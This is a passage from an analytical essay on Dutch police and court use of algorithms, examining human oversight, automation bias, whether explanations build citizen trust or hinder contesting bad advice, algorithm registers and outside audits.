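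The system's advice is close to worthless if dispatchers follow it only when it matches what they had already decided. Suppose that a dispatcher picks the right road in 60 out of 100 chases and the system does in 75. If she follows the system only when they agree, she will still be right 60 times. Selten and colleagues note that officers may correct faulty recommendations, but that a fair system will not correct officers' biases. Bex remarks that if the system is faster or more accurate in some cases, one would want dispatchers to follow it, and that retraining people is as important as redesigning the AI. These remarks are hard to reconcile with treating dispatchers' independence as reassuring.

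The officers who check pictures of drivers made more effort. In this system, image recognition selects photos of people who seem to be holding a phone, and an officer decides whether they really are. Bex describes a 2024 evaluation that praised the design for protecting privacy, partly because it keeps only pictures the software has flagged and shows only the driver's side of the car. But officers who were unsure photographed the screen with their own phones and sent the picture to a colleague. One would hope that someone overseeing a machine would seek a second opinion, but doing it this way put drivers' pictures on private phones. A button for consulting a colleague inside the system would presumably have prevented this.

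The evaluation also found that many new cars have a sun-blocking film on the windscreen that makes it hard for the software to detect a phone. Drivers of older cars were therefore more likely to be caught. Officers could not have discovered this by checking flagged pictures more carefully, because the software never flagged the drivers behind the film. The system keeps only flagged pictures, so it is difficult to find out afterwards whom it missed.

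### Automation bias and bad overrides

Testerink and colleagues warn that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system recommends, can let AI effectively take the decision even with a human in the loop. But they discuss this as a threat to public trust and say that for this purpose it doesn't matter whether the fear is rational, although it matters greatly to the suspect with the high score.

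Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that most of the evidence is against all three approaches. The first encourages agencies to add a token human check. People could then lose protection under the GDPR, since its right to contest covers only fully automated decisions.

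Discretion doesn't help much if people use it badly. In London, police officers judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but typically to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. On meaningful involvement, Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

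The Dutch studies are compatible with Green's claim that people are bad at telling when to follow a machine and when to overrule it. The staff in them were far from obedient, but officers who accept whatever confirms their first impression fit his description well. The Dutch case workers may also have been unusually well placed to judge the assistant's recommendations, because their department had assessed complaints by hand before it arrived and they had a practised judgment to rely on. Green notes that automating part of a job can erode the skills needed for the rest, in which case their successors may find the recommendation harder to ignore.

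As evidence on the other side, Green mentions a child-welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also thinks that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the system's advice can help. The police could easily try this with dispatchers, provided it doesn't take up time they need during a chase.

### What a judge gets to see

Someone who rejects every recommendation an AI system makes may still depend on it for the facts. Amsterdam researchers Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks (2026) argue in *Loss of Judicial Sight?* that the debate about AI in courts has focused on judges' discretion and neglected their more basic ability to notice which facts of a case matter. They work through three hypothetical cases in which judges use different AI tools. They consider how such tools might sharpen a judge's perception, but conclude that they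 are more likely to draw attention away from the particulars of a case or entrench a bias the judge already has. They expect that if this happened across the judiciary, judges would lose skill and the public would find the courts less fair.

Hypothetical cases can show how this would happen, but not how often it does. Some of Green's evidence does support the mechanism. In experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a risk score. People don't notice this shift, so asking them whether they remain in control would not reveal it.

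In the Dutch court study, the researchers asked the paralegals whether the search for similar cases might bias them. They replied that until then each of them could look up only the cases they had handled personally, so the tool gave them access to more cases. But the software determines which cases appear in the results, and the paralegals have no independent way of knowing which relevant ones it left out. Similarly, the fraud case workers disregard the assistant's conclusion but rely on the facts it extracted, so a misread sentence could still mislead them.

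These questions have become more pressing because Dutch courts recently began using RechtspraakGPT. *AI en rechtspraak* (Beekhof and de Kluiver) discusses the tool from the point of view of civil procedure and legal philosophy. The Norwegian bar association warned in October that AI could influence judges through automation bias (Gräsberg 2026, *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI*).

### Whether ignoring a system is overseeing it

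In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone is assigned to monitor a system and intervene when necessary. They consider it successful if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people bear responsibility but cannot prevent harm.

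By this definition, the fraud case workers were not overseeing the assistant, though they did protect some people from its mistakes. If it wrongly advised a complainant against filing a report and she filed one anyway, a case worker who ignored the advice would still assess her complaint on its merits. But if she accepted the advice, no case worker would see her case. Ignoring the advice also doesn't correct the rule or text pattern that produced it, so the next complainant gets the same answer.

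Gaube and colleagues call for a second layer of oversight, in which people review many cases over a longer period and then repair or retrain the system. The police could record every case in which a case worker disagrees with the assistant. They could also phone a sample of the people who gave up after being advised not to file. The work would be dull, and somebody would need the time and authority to do it.

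Green would start earlier, before an agency adopts a system. He proposes that the agency should have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and provide evidence that the people who are supposed to oversee it can do so. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had been able to review this justification and a democratic process had approved it. If the police had to do this for system B, the woman with the high score could find out who had approved it and on what evidence. To learn why her own score was high, she would still depend on an officer willing to assess her case from scratch.

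## Whether openness lets citizens and outsiders hold an institution to account

The public review that Green proposes works only if people outside the police can learn which systems the police use and how. Bex and his colleagues have studied this openness for years, mostly to find out whether it makes citizens trust the police. They have done much less research on whether it helps citizens correct the police when a system is wrong.

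### The algorithm, the organisation and the law

In their 2023 chapter on autonomous police AI, Testerink, Nieuwenhuizen and Bex distinguish three levels of transparency. The micro level concerns an algorithm and the people who use it. The police are transparent at this level when the fraud reporting assistant shows a complainant why it advises her not to file a report. The meso level concerns the organisation. For example, a register of all police algorithms could list who helped to develop each one, which department is responsible for it and how staff monitor it. The macro level concerns the law. The police can explain, for instance, that some of their algorithms fall under the GDPR, while the Dutch Police Data Act applies when they process personal data to investigate crimes.

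A complainant who thinks the assistant's advice is wrong needs the reasons for it. A journalist who suspects that the advice is often wrong needs the monitoring results, and a lawyer who doubts that the police may use such a tool at all needs its legal basis. Esther Nieuwenhuizen, who wrote her doctoral thesis on the subject, concluded that no single form of openness serves every audience, according to Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*. She also thinks that an organisation that cannot explain an algorithm's decisions, or how its staff use them, should ask whether to use the algorithm at all.

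The chapter recommends openness mainly to secure trust. Testerink and his co-authors hope that it will remove irrational fears and win support for autonomous systems. They also write that some distrust is healthy, since nobody would notice abuses without it. The aims of winning support and noticing abuses conflict when a system is bad, because openness should then make people trust it less.

### Whether explanations make people follow advice

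Nieuwenhuizen, Albert Meijer, Bex and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen used a mock version of the fraud reporting assistant to test how explanations affect trust. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) presents their two survey experiments, with 717 and 1,005 participants. The system told participants that their case was probably not criminal fraud and advised them not to report it. Participants then chose whether to report it anyway.

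The first experiment compared a procedural explanation (how the system arrives at its advice), a rationale (why it gave this advice) and both together. The second tested whether it helped to also tell people how to get the result they wanted. According to Bex, 40 to 60% of the people who received no explanation still filed a report, compared with 20 to 35% of those who received one. He concludes that explanations increase citizens' trust.

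According to Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police*, 72% of real complainants filed a report despite the assistant's advice not to, when the tool gave only its original explanations. In the experiment, justifying the specific decision had reduced the share to 9.4%, which is lower than Bex's figure. The police therefore asked Nieuwenhuizen to rewrite the explanation for every case in which the assistant advises against reporting.

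In a 2023 footnote, Bex wrote that about 60% of real users filed a report despite an explanation, according to the police's internal evaluations. If those users saw the new texts, the rewriting may have helped a little, though other things may also have changed. There was some evidence that real complainants were angrier than the participants, because they had lost actual money and wanted the police to help them get it back.

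Bex also uses the experiments to support his case for explicit rules, writing that only a system containing such rules can give explanations of this kind. But the procedural explanation also increased trust, and a developer can describe a procedure for a learned model too. The paper suggests that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains, in which case the police could win trust with reasons that are wrong. However, Utrecht University's early account describes a large effect for justifications and only a small one for procedural explanations, so the content may matter somewhat.

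Trust is also a poor guide to which kind of openness an institution should provide. In *Explaining why the computer says no*, Grimmelikhuijsen gave people scenarios about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the algorithm increased trust more than making it accessible. But a journalist or a defence expert who wants to test an algorithm needs access to it, and an institution that cared only about trust would have little reason to grant that access.

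In 2025, Nieuwenhuizen, Trehan and Porumbescu published a further survey experiment, this one about the institutions around the algorithm, in the context of predictive policing (the use of data to forecast crime). In his 2026 lecture, Bex cites it as showing that new AI legislation, such as the AI Act, does not by itself increase citizens' trust. A survey can vary what people hear about the law but not how well the law protects them, so the result doesn't show that the legislation fails. It is sensible for people to wait and see what a law does before they trust the police more.

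### Following advice and recognising bad advice

More trust can mean less contestability, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the assistant advises 1,000 people not to report, and this advice is wrong for 100 of them. Suppose also that 50% of people ignore the advice when it comes without an explanation, and 30% when it comes with one. If the wrongly advised behave like the rest, 50 of them report anyway without an explanation and 30 with one. With the explanation, the police receive 180 fewer needless reports, but 20 more people with a good case don't report.

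An explanation helps people challenge advice only if the two groups react differently to it, with most of the 900 accepting the advice and most of the 100 seeing what is wrong with theirs. The experiments could not show whether this happens. Nieuwenhuizen and her co-authors write in *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), a conference abstract about the same two experiments, that every participant saw the same advice. To test for contestability, they would have had to give some participants mistaken advice and count how many noticed.

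Other researchers have compared good and bad advice. Selten and colleagues cite an experiment by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021) in which explanations, including those that stated a rule, persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations about managing diabetes. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) examines whether explanations in predictive policing lead to appropriate trust, meaning that people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Explanations combining text and images made retired police officers trust the system more but did not improve their decisions, and none of the explanations made trust more appropriate.

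These studies don't rule out that a better explanation would work, and two of the reasons Nieuwenhuizen wrote into the assistant suggest how explanations might be improved. One reason is that the complainant hasn't waited long enough, which she can check because she knows when she ordered the product. The other is that the police system lists the web shop as trustworthy. She can't check that, and she may assume the police know better, even if a fraudster has copied the real shop's website. To check it, she would need to know which shop the police had looked up and when.

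In the experiments, reporting against the advice counts as a lack of trust. But filing a report is also the obvious way for a complainant to contest the assistant's advice. The 60% who persisted in practice may include many people who simply wanted their money back and some who correctly saw that the advice was wrong. A fall in that percentage would be an improvement only if the people who were right to disagree kept reporting.

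People need more than the ability to see a mistake. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed people about an algorithm for detecting illegal holiday rentals. She found that contesting a decision is cooperative work. People need help making sense of the decision and support from others, and what they can achieve depends on their contact with officials and third parties. The fraud reporting assistant now asks questions that case workers used to ask by email, which saves time but removes one point of contact with them. A phone number next to the advice might help a confused complainant more than a longer explanation would.

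In a later online experiment, Yurrita Semperena found that explanations and a way to appeal each made people consider the procedure or the information they received fairer. Feeling fairly treated, like trust, matters to the person concerned, but it doesn't show that an appeal would change a wrong decision.

### Assessments and registers

Some mistakes are invisible to the people they affect, however good the explanation. Only someone who can look at many cases or at the organisation itself can find them. In the Netherlands, public bodies can begin with an assessment of whether an algorithm might violate human rights. The government has a standard questionnaire for this, which Janneke Gerards and colleagues developed at Utrecht University and revised in 2026. The AI Act will require public bodies to do a similar assessment before they use most high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed this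 and the other duties for such systems.

An assessment can require officials to write down, before they start, what a system is for and whom it could harm. If the police predict that few victims will drop a justified complaint, somebody can later hold them to that prediction. But the organisation that wants the system usually does the assessment itself, and outsiders can use the result only if they can read it.

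Algorithm registers are meant for outsiders. The Dutch government launched the first version of its national Algorithm Register on 21 December 2022, according to NL Digital Government, and the fraud reporting assistant now has an entry. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people from public organisations, oversight authorities and watchdog groups, and analysed 33 policy documents. She found that organisations disclose information selectively and that the watchdogs and oversight authorities do not find the registers useful. She calls filling them in "a meaningful box-ticking exercise", because having to describe an algorithm may lead an organisation to use it more responsibly.

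This effect could benefit citizens who never open the register, but it presumably depends on officials expecting somebody to read what they write. If watchdogs stop looking because they learn nothing from the entries, the pressure on officials will weaken. The AI Act adds little public pressure for police systems, since it places them in a non-public section of the EU's database.

Bex asks in the lecture whether the new laws and checks on AI really work or are mostly safeguards on paper. He is investigating this with Tynke Schepers and others in *More than a ritual*, a study that was under review when he gave the lecture. Its title suggests that they find some real effect, but Bex leaves the question open in the lecture. One useful measure would be how often an assessment or register entry has led the police to change or abandon a system.

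### What outside investigators found

Two investigations by outsiders went further than the registers. The Netherlands Court of Audit examines how the government spends money and carries out policy. In *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), it tested nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. One of the six was the police's Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where and when crime is likely. Testerink and colleagues report that the system fell short on every part the auditors tested. Among other things, the police did not check it for bias.

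Amnesty International's *We Sense Trouble* (2020) examined a police project in Roermond that used cameras and other sensors to pick out cars whose occupants might be travelling thieves. Cars with Eastern European number plates received higher risk scores. A Romanian driver whom the police stopped would have had little chance of discovering this, because the stop alone couldn't have shown him that Dutch drivers scored lower. Amnesty could identify this factor because it examined the project as a whole. Anyone could then understand the objection to it without knowing how the rest of the system worked.

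In their 2023 chapter, Testerink and his co-authors treat both reports partly as a danger, warning that negative publications can create distrust and make it harder to introduce autonomous systems. But they also use the Court of Audit's report as an example of transparency about the law, and credit it with starting a debate inside and outside the police. The second view fits better with accountability, because citizens have a reason to distrust a system that nobody checks for bias, and the remedy is to check it.

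The Court of Audit reports to parliament but can't order the police to switch an algorithm off, and Amnesty can only publicize its findings. The Dutch data protection authority has stronger powers and can investigate on its own initiative, while a court can act only if somebody brings it a case. A register could help if each entry listed the faults auditors had found, what the police had repaired and who had checked the repair. Outsiders could then learn whether anything had changed without investigating the same system again.

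### Police and courts in charge of their own AI

When he was appointed, Bex told Utrecht University that institutions on which the rule of law depends, including the police and the courts, "should themselves take responsibility" for AI. He wants them to work with universities to develop and regulate it, guided by European values and fundamental rights. In the lecture he adds that his work with the police and courts has shown that an organisation doesn't have to be Google or OpenAI to build responsible AI.

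A police force has good practical reasons to build its own tool. It can read the rules, change them after a complaint and show them to a judge, whereas a force that buys a tool may depend on a supplier that treats the details as a trade secret. But taking responsibility can mean either doing the work or answering for it. An institution can do the work itself, with a university as its partner, but to be accountable it must also answer to someone outside that partnership.

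One can object that a laboratory embedded in the police studies its own partner's systems. Its researchers hold posts at both the police and a university. The citizen experiments belong to ALGOPOL, a Utrecht project on police algorithms. Utrecht University's *ALGOPOL* (2023) calls the research independent and adds that its results "contribute to enhancing the legitimacy of the police". Researchers can't know this in advance unless they expect not to find reasons to trust the police less. Nieuwenhuizen also rewrote the assistant's explanations after testing them, so she would be judging her own texts if she evaluated the new version. However, the Dutch Research Council funded the experiments without taking part in them, and the results went through peer review.

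Bex argues that only working with a system in practice shows what it really does. He regards the real world as the true test of both AI and law, a test his own field long neglected. A 2015 review found that only 7% of articles in the field's main journal tested a system's usability in operation. By Bex's informal count for 2023, at least 30% of the articles presenting an application involved users or experts in some way.

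The case of the fraud reporting assistant supports Bex. Only the police's own data showed that about 60% of real users went on to report, whereas the experiments alone suggested that an explanation stops most people from reporting. Bex published that figure although it weakened his result, and researchers from his circle also reported that case workers ignored the assistant's recommendations. This is some evidence that the partnership does not suppress unwelcome findings.

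It may still influence which questions researchers ask. The citizen experiments measured whether people trusted and followed the police's advice, which matters to a force that receives too many unfounded reports. They did not measure how many people with a good case gave up. The Court of Audit and Amnesty, which had no stake in making the systems acceptable, looked for bias and discrimination.

Researchers also don't have to be partners to study the police from the inside. The 2023 chapter praises the ethnographer Lauren Waardenburg, whom the police allowed to follow their work for a long period. Her university, the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, is not one of the lab's founders. The police could give researchers like her the assistant's records and let them choose their own questions and publish whatever they find. The researchers could start by counting how many people who followed the advice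 not to report had been defrauded.
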